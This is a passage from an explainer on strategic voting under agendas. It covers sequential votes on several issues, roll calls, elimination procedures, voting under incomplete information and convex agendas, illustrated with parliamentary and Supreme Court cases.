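| *x* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| *y* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *z* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Sincere voters choose *y*, the Condorcet winner, for an average utility of about 0.67. Suppose instead that all three think *x* would defeat *z* with probability 0.9 and *y* would defeat *z* with probability 0.7. A and B then expect a utility of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from a first vote for *x* and 0.7 from a first vote for *y*. They vote for *x*, which wins both ballots, and the average rises to about 0.93. A and B lose a little by being too cautious, since *y* would in fact have defeated *z*, while C gains a lot.

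The example also shows that a Condorcet winner can lose when strategic voters are uncertain. If their beliefs are wrong enough, strategic voting can lower the average instead. In another of Lehtinen's examples, a voter wrongly expects their favourite to lose the last ballot, abandons it, and ends up with their second choice.

Lehtinen argues that such votes tend to offset one another in large groups, with some voters switching from *x* to *y* and others from *y* to *x*. Voters are more willing to switch to a second choice they like nearly as much as their first, so an alternative with strong support gains more of these votes than it loses.

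To test this, Lehtinen ran 10,000 simulated elections for each combination of settings, with 201 voters and three alternatives. Each voter was equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. Voters received noisy signals of how many others preferred *x* to *z* and *y* to *z*, and the errors ranged from zero to larger than the real variation in the numbers. Lehtinen also varied how much voters' strength of preference depended on their ranking, for example by making those who ranked *x* second like it more than those who ranked *y* second liked *y*.

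Under amendment agendas, strategic voting raised average utility in almost all settings. It made practically no difference when strength of preference was unrelated to the rankings, and the gain grew as the two became more closely linked. Voters with perfect information did worse on average than those with noisy signals. This fits the theory, because fully informed voters choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, even if the majority prefers it only slightly. The gains were modest, and in the main comparison the averages for both kinds of voter lay roughly between 0.51 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

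Under successive agendas, sincere voters seldom adopt the alternative that comes up first, so strategic voting helped when that alternative had strong support. When its support was weak and strength of preference was closely tied to the rankings, strategic voting lowered the average.

Adding up utilities assumes that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. Lehtinen rescaled the utilities of different groups of voters in several ways, and strategic voting still did better than sincere voting under amendment agendas. But Lehtinen expects sincere voting to do better on any measure that uses only rankings, because the benefit of strategic voting comes entirely from strength of preference.

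The simulated elections were also unusually close, because every ranking was equally likely. Lehtinen chose this to produce many cases in which strategic votes mattered, so the simulations do not show how often they matter in real legislatures. The simulations cover only three alternatives, and in the main results every voter votes strategically. If strategic voters are a random subset of voters, the gains are similar but smaller. If they mainly support one side, nothing offsets their votes, and the gains may shrink or turn into losses.

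## What changes when the ballots are on separate issues, or voters vote one at a time?

In the agendas so far, voters choose one alternative from a list. Many groups instead vote on several projects in turn and may approve any number of them. Suppose a town with three voters decides first whether to build a swimming pool and then whether to build a tennis court. The alternatives are four packages: both, the pool only, the court only, and neither.

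```
               build the pool?
              /               \
           yes                 no
            |                   |
    build the court?    build the court?
       /       \           /       \
     yes        no       yes        no
      |          |        |          |
    both     pool only  court only  neither
```

The two votes form an agenda, so the earlier results about Condorcet winners and the top cycle still hold. But voters now have opinions about each project as well as each package, and a voter's opinion of one project may depend on whether the other passes.

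### When the first vote depends on the second

This example comes from Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | both | pool only | court only |
| Second | court only | both | neither |
| Third | pool only | court only | pool only |
| Worst | neither | neither | both |

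Voter 1 wants as much built as possible. Voter 2 wants the pool, and would like a court only if there is no pool. Voter 3 wants the court and opposes the pool, but would rather not pay for a court as well if the town builds the pool.

If all three vote sincerely, voters 1 and 2 approve the pool. Voters 2 and 3 then reject the court, and the town gets only the pool, which is voter 1's third choice.

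A voter who looks ahead sees that the vote on the pool determines whether the court passes. If the pool passes, the court fails by two votes to one, but if the pool fails, all three vote for the court. The first vote is therefore a choice between only the pool and only the court, and voters 1 and 3 prefer the court. Voter 1 votes against a pool they want, and gets their second choice instead of their third.

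Voter 1 is better off with each project than without it, whether or not the other is built. The reason for voter 1 to vote against the pool is that voters 2 and 3 will support a court only if there is no pool.

The results also change if the town votes on the court first.

| Order of votes | Sincere voters | Voters who look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then court | Pool only | Court only |
| Court, then pool | Both | Pool only |

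When the court is voted on first, it is voter 3 who regrets voting sincerely. Voters 1 and 3 approve the court, then voters 1 and 2 add the pool, which gives voter 3 their least preferred package. If voter 3 had voted against the court, only the pool would have passed. The order matters because the packages form a majority cycle, in which the court and pool together beat the court alone, the court alone beats the pool alone, and the pool alone beats the two together.

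A voter who cannot tell how the later vote will go has to forecast it. For issues measured on a scale, such as spending levels, *Voting One Issue at a Time* (1983) shows that voters who dislike risk and maximize expected utility can each vote as if the later issue were sure to come out at its expected value.

### Separable preferences

A voter has separable preferences if the side they prefer on each issue doesn't depend on how the other issues turn out. Voter 1 has separable preferences, but voters 2 and 3 do not.

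Sincere voting on a series of yes-or-no issues is safe when everyone's preferences are separable, meaning that no voter's preference on one issue depends on the decisions on the others. On the last issue, each voter supports the side they prefer, so the same side wins whatever happened before. The two possible results of the next-to-last vote therefore differ only on that vote's issue, and each voter should again support the side they prefer. The same reasoning applies to every earlier vote. Gerald Kramer studied sophisticated voting over several issues in 1972, and Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, credits the result for yes-or-no bills to a 1975 paper by John Ferejohn.

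The guarantee covers each voter's own choice, but the group can still do badly. *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) gives an example, restated here for the town. One voter wants both projects. A second wants the court but cares more about stopping the pool, and a third wants the pool but cares more about stopping the court. Each project passes by two votes to one, although the second and third voters would both rather have neither. They cannot get that result by looking ahead, because if they joined forces to defeat the pool, the second voter would then vote for the court, and it would pass.

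With three projects, a group can miss a package that every voter prefers. Suppose each of three voters opposes a different project and cares more about stopping it than about getting the other two. Every project passes by two votes to one, though all three voters would have preferred to build nothing. No voter would gain by changing only their own votes, because that could only defeat projects they like.

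Miller shows that when preferences are separable, the package made up of the majority's choice on every issue always belongs to the top cycle. Any other package can be turned into it by changing one issue at a time, and a majority supports each change. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is this package.

### Why voting in turn is safer than voting all at once

Referendums often put several questions to voters on the same day. Suppose three voters each want a different two of three projects, and everyone ranks building all three last because of the cost. If each votes for the two they want, all three projects pass by two votes to one, and the town gets the package that everyone likes least.

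If the town votes on the projects in turn, this cannot happen. Once the first two have passed, the third vote is a choice between two projects and three, and everyone votes against the third. The last vote in any sequence is between two complete packages, so the winner beats at least one other package, even if everyone votes sincerely.

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that when some voters' preferences are not separable, majority votes on separate questions can fail to select a Condorcet winner, and can even select a package that every other package beats or that all voters rank last. They report a case of this kind from a vote held on the internet. They conclude that voting in turn and trading votes both prevent the two worst results, and that legislatures are better placed than referendums to allow either.

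Voting strategically is also harder when the questions are decided simultaneously. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that the best vote on one question depends on whether the others will pass, which voters should estimate by assuming their own vote is pivotal. When the questions are decided in sequence, voters already know the earlier results.

### How low the winner can rank

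Voting on the issues in turn rules out the very worst package, but not those just above it. With *p* yes-or-no issues there are 2^*p* packages, and the town's tree gains a level for each issue. Xia and colleagues find the result by working back from the last vote, then ask how low the voter who likes the winner most can rank it.

Suppose there are *p* issues, no ties and at least 2*p*² + 1 voters. Then there are rankings for which even the voter who ranks the winner highest has only ⌊*p*/2 + 1⌋ packages below it, where the brackets mean rounding down. In these rankings, all voters also prefer the same 2^*p* − *p*(*p* + 1)/2 packages to the winner. With ten issues there are 1,024 packages, and 201 voters are enough. Every voter may then rank the winner 1,018th or lower, and all of them may prefer the same 969 packages to it.

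The winner can rank so low because it is compared with very few other packages. With ten issues, it meets one opponent per issue as the voters work back through the tree, and is never compared with the other 1,013 packages. The ten comparisons also keep it from ranking any lower. A majority prefers the winner in each one, so at least one voter must prefer it in six or more, and that voter ranks it above at least six other packages.

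Changing the order of the issues does not always help. Xia and colleagues construct rankings for which one package, *w*, wins in every order, although all voters place it among the bottom *p* + 2. In these rankings, *w* beats each of its neighbours, the packages that differ from it on just one issue, and each neighbour beats all the remaining packages. Whichever issue comes last, *w* first meets the neighbour that differs on that issue, and wins. At the vote before, *w* meets another neighbour, which has defeated its own opponent, and wins again. The same happens at every earlier vote, so *w* meets only its neighbours.

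This pattern arises when slightly more than half the voters rank nearly everything else above *w* and its neighbours, and *w* just above the neighbours. The other voters rank the neighbours first and *w* last. The construction needs at least 2^(*p*+1) voters, or 2,048 for ten issues.

With four or more issues and enough voters, there are also rankings for which any package can win, depending on the order in which the issues come up.

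Restrictions on preferences make the worst case milder. The table shows the highest rank any voter gives the winner in the worst case, with ten issues and enough voters. A range means the exact worst case lies within it.

| Voters' preferences | Sincere voters | Voters who look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred side on each issue depends only on issues already decided | 961st to 993rd | 1,015th to 1,018th |
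| Separable | 961st to 993rd | 961st to 993rd |
| An earlier issue always matters more than all later ones together | 256th | 256th |

The pool and the court belong in the first row, since all three voters have a fixed opinion on the pool and know whether it passed when they vote on the court. In that row, the worst case is worse under sophisticated voting than under sincere voting. In the other two rows, sincere and sophisticated voters reach the same result. The last row describes a group whose members agree on which business is most important and deal with it first.

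All these figures come from rankings built to produce a bad result, so they show what can happen but not how often similar results occur. They also depend on the assumption that voters cannot make binding agreements, although every voter in the ten-issue example would gain from one.

### Roll calls between two alternatives

In a roll call, members vote aloud one after another, and each knows the votes already cast. With two alternatives, *x* and *y*, this doesn't change the result if voters look ahead. At any point, *x* will win if enough of the remaining voters prefer it to supply the votes it still needs.

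This is clear when only one voter remains. Now suppose it is true from the next voter onward, and consider the current one.

- A voter who prefers *x* and votes for it lowers both numbers by one, so the comparison between them stays the same. Voting for *y* would only make things worse for *x*.
- A voter who prefers *y* and votes for it changes neither number. Voting for *x* would only help *x*.

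At the start of the roll call, the rule implies that *x* wins if a majority prefers it. But individual votes can be misleading. If four of five members prefer *x*, the first of them to vote can choose *y* at no risk, because the other three can still give *x* the three votes it needs.

Sloth (1990), *Non-Cooperative Models of Voting*, uses roll-call voting to simplify the theory. A journal article followed, Sloth (1993), *The Theory of Voting and Equilibria in Noncooperative Games*. In a secret ballot, the theory has to exclude weakly dominated plans, because otherwise it would allow unanimous votes for an alternative that nobody prefers. In a roll call, it is enough to require that no voter could do better at any point by changing their own votes. If three voters all prefer *x*, for example, the first can vote for it, and the second will then see that one more vote secures it.

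Sloth proved that, for two alternatives, such equilibria in a roll call give exactly the same results as sophisticated voting in a secret ballot. The same is true of a fixed agenda with several ballots if voters' plans are stationary, which broadly means that the plans do not depend on irrelevant details of the past. With strict rankings, working back through a roll call leads to only one result, so this condition does not affect it. The committee with the majority cycle therefore still adopts *b* when it votes aloud by amendment agenda in the order *a*, *b*, *c*.

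### Three or more alternatives on one ballot

The equivalence depends on each ballot offering only two options. If voters take turns choosing among three or more alternatives, and the alternative with the most votes wins, looking ahead can lead to strange results. Vincent Conitzer and Lirong Xia studied these contests in 2010 as "Stackelberg voting games", named after an economic model in which one firm moves first and others respond.

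*Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives a two-voter example from Conitzer and Xia. Voter 1 votes first and ranks the alternatives *a c b*. Voter 2 ranks them *b a c*. A tie between *c* and *b* goes to *c*, and a tie between *b* and *a* goes to *b*.

If voter 1 votes for *a*, voter 2 votes for *b*, and *b* wins the tie, which is voter 1's worst result. If voter 1 votes for *c*, *c* wins whatever voter 2 does. So voter 1 votes for *c*, although both voters prefer *a* to *c*. Both would gain if voter 2 promised to support *a* and kept the promise, but once voter 1 had voted for *a*, voter 2 would do better to vote for *b*.

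If we add 97 alternatives next to *a* in both rankings, and below *b* in the tie-breaking order, *c* still wins by the same argument, although both voters now prefer 98 of the other 99 alternatives to it. Conitzer and Xia also proved that, under most common voting rules, the winner may be an alternative that almost every voter ranks last or next to last.

The first voter sometimes even has to vote for their worst alternative to get their best. In another example from Babichenko and colleagues, four voters vote in turn, with the same rule for ties.

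| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *c* | *a* | *a* | *b* |
| Middle | *a* | *c* | *c* | *a* |
| Worst | *b* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| Vote when all look ahead | *b* | *c* | *c* | *b* |

Here *a* is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by three votes to one. If voter 1 votes sincerely for *c*, voters 2 and 3 vote for *a*. Voter 4 can no longer get *b* elected and prefers *a* to *c*, so *a* wins.

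If voter 1 votes for *b*, voters 2 and 3 can't stop *b* by both voting for *a*, because voter 4 would then vote for *b*, and *b* would win the tie. They can stop *b* only by voting for *c*, which wins a tie with *b*. Voter 1 therefore gets *c*, their first choice, by voting for *b*, their last choice.

Under an agenda, a Condorcet winner always wins if everyone looks ahead, because each vote is then a choice between two final results. But with three alternatives on one ballot, a vote for *b* can hurt *a* and so help *c*.

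Babichenko and colleagues worked out how many alternatives each kind of failure requires under plurality voting, in which each voter may support one alternative, and approval voting, in which each may support any number. They considered two ways of breaking ties, by a fixed order or at random.

| Failure | Plurality, fixed order | Plurality, random | Approval, fixed order | Approval, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
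| The Condorcet winner loses | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An alternative that loses to every other wins | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An alternative wins or ties for first although every voter prefers the same other one | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With random tie-breaking, the inferior alternative only ties for first place in the examples for the last row. The paper leaves open whether it can win outright. None of the failures can occur with two alternatives.

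### Taking turns to strike alternatives out

Voters who act one at a time can also choose by elimination, each in turn striking out one alternative until only one remains. Pavloff, Cazenave and Lang (2022), in *Sequential Elimination Voting Games*, found that when everyone looks ahead, the result is the one sincere voters would reach if they took their turns in reverse order.

The reason is that the last voter will strike out their least favourite alternative if it is still there, so nobody else needs to use a turn on it. With that alternative set aside, the same reasoning applies to the next-to-last voter, and so on back to the first.

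Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 rank four alternatives *a b c d*, *c b a d* and *c a d b*, and take turns, in that order, striking one out. Sincere voters remove *d*, then *a*, then *b*, which leaves *c*. Taking the voters in reverse order and removing each one's least preferred remaining alternative gives the outcome when they look ahead. This removes *b* for voter 3, *d* for voter 2 and *c* for voter 1, which leaves *a*. In the actual vote, voter 1 goes first and strikes out *c*, the Condorcet winner, relying on the others to remove *b* and *d*.

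This procedure can therefore reject a Condorcet winner too, but it never selects an alternative that everyone likes less than another, because sincere voters in any order would strike out the worse of the two first. It also gives each voter some protection, since a voter with two turns never ends up with either of their two least favourite alternatives. If the order of turns reads the same forwards and backwards, such as 1, 2, 2, 1 for five alternatives, looking ahead does not change the result.

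## When is the sincere vote also the best vote?

So far, the voters who look ahead have known one another's preferences. Members of a real committee usually have to guess them. They then can't work back from the last votes, because a last vote between *b* and *c* could go either way, which makes each side of an earlier vote a gamble. Under some agendas, though, the sincere vote is best whatever the others prefer.

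### What an even split reveals

A voter who is unsure of the others' preferences should, like a strategic juror, vote as if the others were evenly split. Voters should also consider what they could infer about the others' preferences from such a split, because the same people will decide the later votes.

Kleiner and Moldovanu illustrate this with three alternatives on a line, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Single-peaked preferences allow four rankings: 1 2 3, 2 1 3, 2 3 1 and 3 2 1. Suppose there are three voters, each equally likely to have any of these rankings and knowing only their own. They vote first between 1 and 2, then between the winner and 3. Suppose also that anyone who ranks 3 first votes for 1 on the first ballot, because 1 may be easier to defeat than 2 on the second. All other votes are sincere.

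A voter who ranks 3 first is pivotal on the first ballot if the other two split between 1 and 2. The one who votes for 1 ranks either 1 or 3 first. If that voter ranks 3 first, then 3 has two supporters and wins anyway. The pivotal voter's choice therefore matters only if the one who votes for 1 also ranks 1 first, and then the result depends on the supporter of 2.

| Pivotal voter's first vote | If the supporter of 2 ranks 2 1 3 | If the supporter of 2 ranks 2 3 1 |
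|---|---|---|
| For 2 (sincere) | 2 wins | 2 wins |
| For 1 (insincere) | 1 wins | 3 wins |

A sincere vote secures the voter's second choice. An insincere vote gives an even chance of the first choice or the last, and is worth casting if the voter values 2 at less than the average of the other two. If all such voters feel this way, these votes are an equilibrium. The Condorcet winner, 2, then loses on the first ballot whenever the three voters have three different favourites, which happens in 12 of the 64 combinations of rankings. If the voters had known one another's preferences and looked ahead, 2 would have won every time.

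### A favourite that loses

Ordeshook and Palfrey proved in *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* (1988) that when voters don't know one another's preferences, a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee ranks it first.

A 101-member version of the committee with the majority cycle shows how this can happen. Each member has a 90 per cent chance of ranking the alternatives *a b c*, a 5 per cent chance of *b c a*, and a 5 per cent chance of *c a b*. Everyone knows these odds but not the others' rankings. The committee votes by amendment agenda, in the order *a*, *b*, *c*.

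Suppose that on the first ballot the members who rank *c* first vote for *a* and everyone else votes for *b*. If a member with the ranking *a b c* votes for *a* instead, the change matters only if the other 100 members split evenly. The 50 others voting for *a* would then all rank *c* first and support *c* in the final ballot. So *a* could defeat *c* only if all 50 members who voted for *b* also had the ranking *a b c*, which has a probability of (0.9/0.95)⁵⁰, or about 7 per cent. If *b* went forward instead, it would certainly defeat *c*, by 51 to 50. The member therefore does better to vote for *b*, unless they like *b* hardly any better than *c*. Everybody with that ranking reasons in the same way, so *b* wins by a wide margin, although about 91 of the 101 members like *a* best.

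Sincere voting would not be an equilibrium here either. If all members voted sincerely, an even split would mean that 50 of them had the ranking *b c a*. Those 50 would vote for *c* against *a* in the final ballot, and *a* would again have about a 7 per cent chance of winning.

The members base their votes on an even split, which will almost never happen because it requires 50 members who rank *c* first, and everyone expects only about five. Lehtinen argues that it is rational to choose a vote by considering the case in which it decides the ballot, but irrational to form beliefs about the other voters by assuming that this case has occurred. A voter who does this with poor knowledge of how common each ranking is may do worse than by voting sincerely. Voters who estimated the final ballot from the overall odds would expect *a* to beat *c* easily, and would vote for *a*. Lehtinen also finds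 it implausible that uncertain voters would rule out three of the six possible rankings, as Ordeshook and Palfrey's model requires.

Uncertainty also weakens two other conclusions about known preferences. When sophisticated voters know each other's preferences, a setter who can obtain an alternative through a long amendment agenda can also obtain it in two votes. Ordeshook and Palfrey showed that this need not hold when preferences are private. They also found that non-binding votes, such as straw polls, can then change the outcome. In the committee of 101, an honest show of hands would save *a*. But once ballots reveal preferences, voters may have a reason to mislead the others in an early vote.

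### Taking the extremes first

A voter in this position needs good estimates of the others' preferences and a long calculation, but some voting orders make both unnecessary. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives 1 2 3, 2 3 1 and 3 2 1, and could vote under either of two amendment agendas.

| | 1 against 2, winner against 3 | 1 against 3, winner against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 2 beats 1, then 2 beats 3 | 3 beats 1, then 2 beats 3 |
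| The voter who ranks 3 first votes for 1 on the first ballot | 1 beats 2, then 3 beats 1 | 1 beats 3, then 2 beats 1 |
| Result for that voter | First choice instead of second | Second choice either way |

Under the order on the left, the third voter gains by supporting their worst alternative, but nobody gains from an insincere vote under the order on the right. The voter who ranks 2 first already gets their favourite, and if either of the others switches sides on the first ballot, 2 still wins the final ballot.

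The first ballot on the left is a choice between {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The set {1, 3} has a gap at 2, so what a voter gets from that side depends heavily on who the other voters are. On the right, the choice is between {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and neither set has a gap. An agenda is convex if each side of every vote covers an unbroken stretch of the line.

A successive agenda is convex if the committee always votes on one of the two outermost alternatives that remain. It can work inwards from one end or alternate between the two. An amendment agenda is convex if each ballot pairs the two outermost alternatives that remain, so the next pairing depends on which one has just won. A fixed order cannot do this with four or more alternatives on a line. With three, it can do so only if the middle one comes last. The usual order in the US Congress, with the status quo last, is therefore convex only when the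 status quo lies between the bill and the amended bill. When the status quo lies at one end, the agenda is not convex, and opponents of a bill can use killer amendments.

Kleiner and Moldovanu proved in 2017 that if preferences are single-peaked and the agenda is convex, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote sincerely at every stage, whatever voters believe about one another and whatever the earlier ballots have revealed. Nobody would regret a sincere vote even after learning everyone else's ranking. If every ballot is decided by simple majority, the group also chooses the Condorcet winner.

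The argument is easiest when the two sides of each vote have no alternative in common, as in a successive agenda.

1. Suppose a vote divides the remaining alternatives into a left side and a right side, and let *k* be the alternative at the right-hand end of the left side.
2. A voter whose favourite is on the left prefers *k* to everything on the right, since *k* is closer to that favourite or is the favourite itself.
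3. The voter is pivotal only if half the others have their favourites on the left and half on the right.
4. If the left side wins, the half whose favourites were on the right will support the side with *k* in every later vote, because *k* is now the closest alternative to them. Together with the pivotal voter, they are a majority.
5. The voter can therefore secure *k* by voting left now. Voting right leads to something worse than *k*.

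In an amendment agenda, the two sides of a vote share some possible results, so the proof needs another step. If an insincere vote led to a result the voter preferred, that result would also have to be available on the sincere side, and the voter could get it there by supporting it in every later ballot. The same proof shows that no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together, which matters in legislatures where parties vote as blocs.

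The guarantee holds only if the others vote sincerely according to rankings that fit the line. Suppose a committee of three uses a successive agenda with the order 1, 2, 3, and one voter ranks the options 2, 1, 3 from best to worst. One colleague always votes no. The other votes yes to 1 but would then vote no to 2, which no sincere voter with single-peaked preferences would do. If the first voter sincerely rejects 1, the committee ends up with 3, the voter's last choice. Voting for 1 would have elected 1, the voter's second choice. Gibbard's theorem does not rule out this limited guarantee, because it concerns strategies that are best whatever the others do.

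Voters can be in equilibrium when they all vote the same way, because no single vote can then change the result. Kleiner and Moldovanu exclude such equilibria by requiring that, at every vote, each voter's choice depend on their preferences. Under a convex agenda, all the remaining equilibria lead to the same result.

### Larger majorities for more extreme proposals

A convex agenda isn't enough to make the sincere vote the best vote when the required majority varies from ballot to ballot. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives 1 2 3, 2 1 3 and 3 2 1, and use a successive agenda with the order 1, 2, 3. Adopting 1 takes two votes, but adopting 2 takes all three. If everyone votes sincerely, only the first voter supports 1, so it fails. The third voter then blocks 2, and 3 wins by default. The second voter, who ranks 3 last, could have gotten 1 by voting for it.

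The problem disappears if 1 needs all three votes and 2 needs only two. The voter with the ranking 2 1 3 is then pivotal on the first ballot only if both colleagues vote for 1. Both colleagues prefer 2 to 3, so 2 is certain to pass on the next ballot if 1 fails.

The general condition is that adopting a more extreme position must take at least as many votes as adopting a more moderate one, in either direction along the line. A constant majority requirement always satisfies it. Kleiner and Moldovanu give Nebraska's limits on local property taxes as an example of rising requirements. A simple majority of the governing body can raise the tax in line with consumer prices, larger increases of up to 5 per cent need a three-quarters majority, and anything above that needs a referendum.

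Subject to this condition, a group can choose the majorities freely. By adjusting them, it can use any convex agenda to carry out any strategy-proof rule for single-peaked voters that treats all voters alike and adopts an alternative everyone ranks first.

### Votes in four institutions

In 2008, the Bundestag voted on how many stem cell lines German scientists could use for research. The four proposals were 0 (a ban), 40 (the existing law), 500 and 888 (full liberalization). The parties let their members vote by conscience, so the outcome was uncertain. The agenda put the extremes first, in the order 888, 0, 500, 40. The proposal for 888 lines failed by 126 to 443, the ban failed by 118 to 442, and the proposal for 500 passed by 346 to 228.

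Three ballots allow eight patterns of votes, of which four fit sincere voting with single-peaked preferences.

| Favourite | Vote on 888 | Vote on 0 | Vote between 500 and 40 | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | 40 | 115 |
| 40 | No | No | 40 | 97 |
| 500 | No | No | 500 | 211 |
| 888 | Yes | No | 500 | 116 |
| Any other pattern | | | | 7 |

Of the 546 members who voted in every ballot without abstaining, 539 fit one of the four patterns. If these votes reveal their favourites, only 211 of them favoured 500, but it was the Condorcet winner because it was the median member's favourite. If it had come up first, sincere votes would have rejected it by 328 to 211.

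We cannot tell from the count whether members looked ahead, because sincere and sophisticated voters cast the same votes under a convex agenda. The count does support the assumption that the proposals lay on one line, since a member who preferred both full liberalization and a ban to the middle options would have voted in a different pattern. The votes also fit the parties' known positions. Of 48 Greens, whose party was traditionally conservative on this issue, 33 voted as supporters of a ban would, and 47 of 54 Liberals voted as supporters of full liberalization would.

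The Swiss upper chamber used a non-convex agenda for a reform of married women's pensions. Members could keep the existing system, in which a wife's pension depended mainly on her husband's contributions, or adopt a moderate or a radical reform. They first chose the radical reform over the moderate one by 24 to 19, then rejected it in favour of the existing system by 30 to 13. If preferences were single-peaked, anyone who sincerely chose the radical reform over the moderate one should also have preferred it to no reform, but at least 11 of its 24 supporters then voted against it. Kleiner and Moldovanu take the case from the political scientist Martin Senti, who concluded that the moderate reform was the Condorcet winner and lost because of strategic votes.

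That conclusion depends on members' preferences fitting the line. Members who ranked the existing system first, the radical reform second and the moderate one last would have cast the same votes sincerely. A member might hold this seemingly odd ranking if they thought a half-finished reform was worse than either a complete one or none.

Each chamber of the Swedish parliament used a convex agenda, but the two agendas combined were not convex. Parliament had to decide whether to give the national riflemen's association 500,000 crowns, 470,000 crowns or nothing. According to *Strategic Voting in Scandinavian Parliaments* (Bjurulf and Niemi 1978), the Social Democrats preferred nothing to the smaller grant, and the smaller grant to the larger. After one chamber voted against giving nothing, 36 of its 39 Social Democrats abstained in the vote between the two grants, and the larger grant won by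 37 to 32.

The other chamber voted to give nothing. When the chambers disagreed, their members voted together on the two results, so the abstainers had in effect chosen the larger grant as the opponent for their favourite, giving nothing. The larger grant won the joint vote by 197 to 168, the worst result for the Social Democrats. Had the 36 voted for the smaller grant, it would have won in their chamber by 68 to 37. Bjurulf and Niemi's evidence suggests that the smaller grant was the Condorcet winner, in which case it would also have defeated giving nothing.

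The US Supreme Court has to vote on the middle alternative first. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case, and five can then affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. Refusing to hear a case leaves the ruling in place but creates no national precedent, so it usually lies between affirming and reversing. A justice who would like to reverse a ruling may therefore vote against hearing the case for fear that the Court would affirm it, and one who likes the ruling may do the same for fear of a reversal. In an abortion case, a clerk advised Justice Thurgood Marshall that this would normally be "a pretty clear grant", but recommended voting against it because it might give the Court an opportunity to overrule *Roe v. Wade*. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite a study by Caldeira, Wright and Zorn that identified 18 such defensive refusals in 1982.

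These cases fit the theory, but Kleiner and Moldovanu chose them to illustrate it, and they are too few to show how often voters exploit a non-convex agenda. Krishna Ladha's broader study of 200 roll calls in Congress covers only votes that happened to run in ideological order. In those votes, support rose or fell smoothly as the proposals changed, without the sudden swing seen in Switzerland.

### Proposers who look ahead

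Votes can also look sincere because of what people choose to propose. Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated Sincerity*, studied amendment voting in which preferences are known and people choose proposals strategically. He proved that sophisticated votes on the resulting agenda are the same as sincere votes.

In the committee of three, voter 1 votes insincerely against *a*, their favourite, because *a* would later lose to *c*. Proposing *a* achieves nothing, since the committee adopts *b* either way. If nobody proposes an alternative that would fail to take its own place in the sophisticated sequence (the list that voters build backward from the end of the agenda), every alternative on the agenda beats all those after it. Whichever of the first two wins the opening ballot will then win all the later ones, so voters choose directly between them and vote for the one they prefer. Voters do the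 same on each later ballot.

Sincere-looking votes are therefore poor evidence that legislators don't look ahead. The strategic thinking may have happened before the first ballot, when somebody chose which proposals to make. Unlike the theorem on convex agendas, this result holds even when preferences don't lie on a line, provided everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

*Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) describes a procedure in which a randomly drawn member, rather than an agenda setter, proposes an alternative in each round. The group votes between it and the previous winner, and the winner of the last round takes effect. In the model, the alternatives are points on a line, each member's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their favourite, and everyone knows how the favourites are distributed.

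Suppose there are two rounds, and the members' favourites are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the median is 0.5. If 0.4 wins the first round, the second proposer can get a majority for anything between 0.4 and 0.6. A first proposer whose favourite is 0.4 could propose it, but the final result would then vary between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.5, and its expected squared distance from 0.4 would be about 0.019. If the member proposes 0.5 instead, nothing can defeat it, and the squared distance is only 0.01. So the member proposes 0.5, the median member's favourite.

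Gersbach and Valkanova find that, under some conditions on the distribution, all proposers do this before the last round, except perhaps those with very extreme favourites, who propose those favourites instead. Two rounds are enough to reach the Condorcet winner if the initial status quo or the first proposer is not extreme. Given these proposals, sincere and sophisticated voters choose the same winner in every round, so it doesn't matter how far ahead voters look. The procedure still requires proposers who look ahead and a very large group. In a small committee, nobody would know the median for certain, and proposals and votes would reveal information about it.

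### How often do issues lie on one line?

The theorem on convex agendas is useful only if members can agree on what counts as extreme. Of the 25 parliaments in Rasch's list from 2000, 16 vote on the most extreme proposal first, so many legislatures evidently think they can identify it. Amounts of money and numbers of cell lines are easy to order, but when an issue has several aspects, whoever arranges the proposals on a line can influence the result. Kleiner and Moldovanu concede that a rigid procedural rule prevents this manipulation better than a rule based on content.

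In 1992, the Bundestag had to choose among seven abortion bills and existing law, because East and West Germany had followed different rules. The bills differed on time limits, compulsory counselling and punishment for women and doctors. Two political scientists, Pappenberger and Wahl, later surveyed more than 70 members and suggested an order for the eight alternatives. Only seven of the members' reported rankings were single-peaked in that order.

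In later work, Kleiner and Moldovanu extend the theorem from lines to trees, which may branch but never form a loop. A voter's preferences are single-peaked on a tree if they like alternatives less the further they lie from their favourite along any path. Majority preferences may then cycle among some alternatives, but there is always a Condorcet winner. Sincere voting remains an equilibrium if the alternatives on each side of every vote form a connected part of the tree. A successive agenda, for example, has to begin with an alternative at the tip of a branch.

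Two trees fit the abortion votes well. One matches the votes of 601 of the 638 members who took part in every ballot, and the other matches 610, although any given tree allows only 8 of the 128 possible voting patterns without abstentions. The winner was a cross-party compromise that allowed abortion after counselling in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. It passed by 355 to 283, and the votes imply that it was the favourite of at most 55 members.

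This fit is less impressive than the stem cell result, because Kleiner and Moldovanu chose the two trees that best matched the votes from 5,040 candidates. They also counted abstentions as signs of indifference, and more than 100 of the members had abstained at least once. The survey is a more independent check. Most of the rankings that members reported were single-peaked on one of the two trees, and no other tree fitted more of them.

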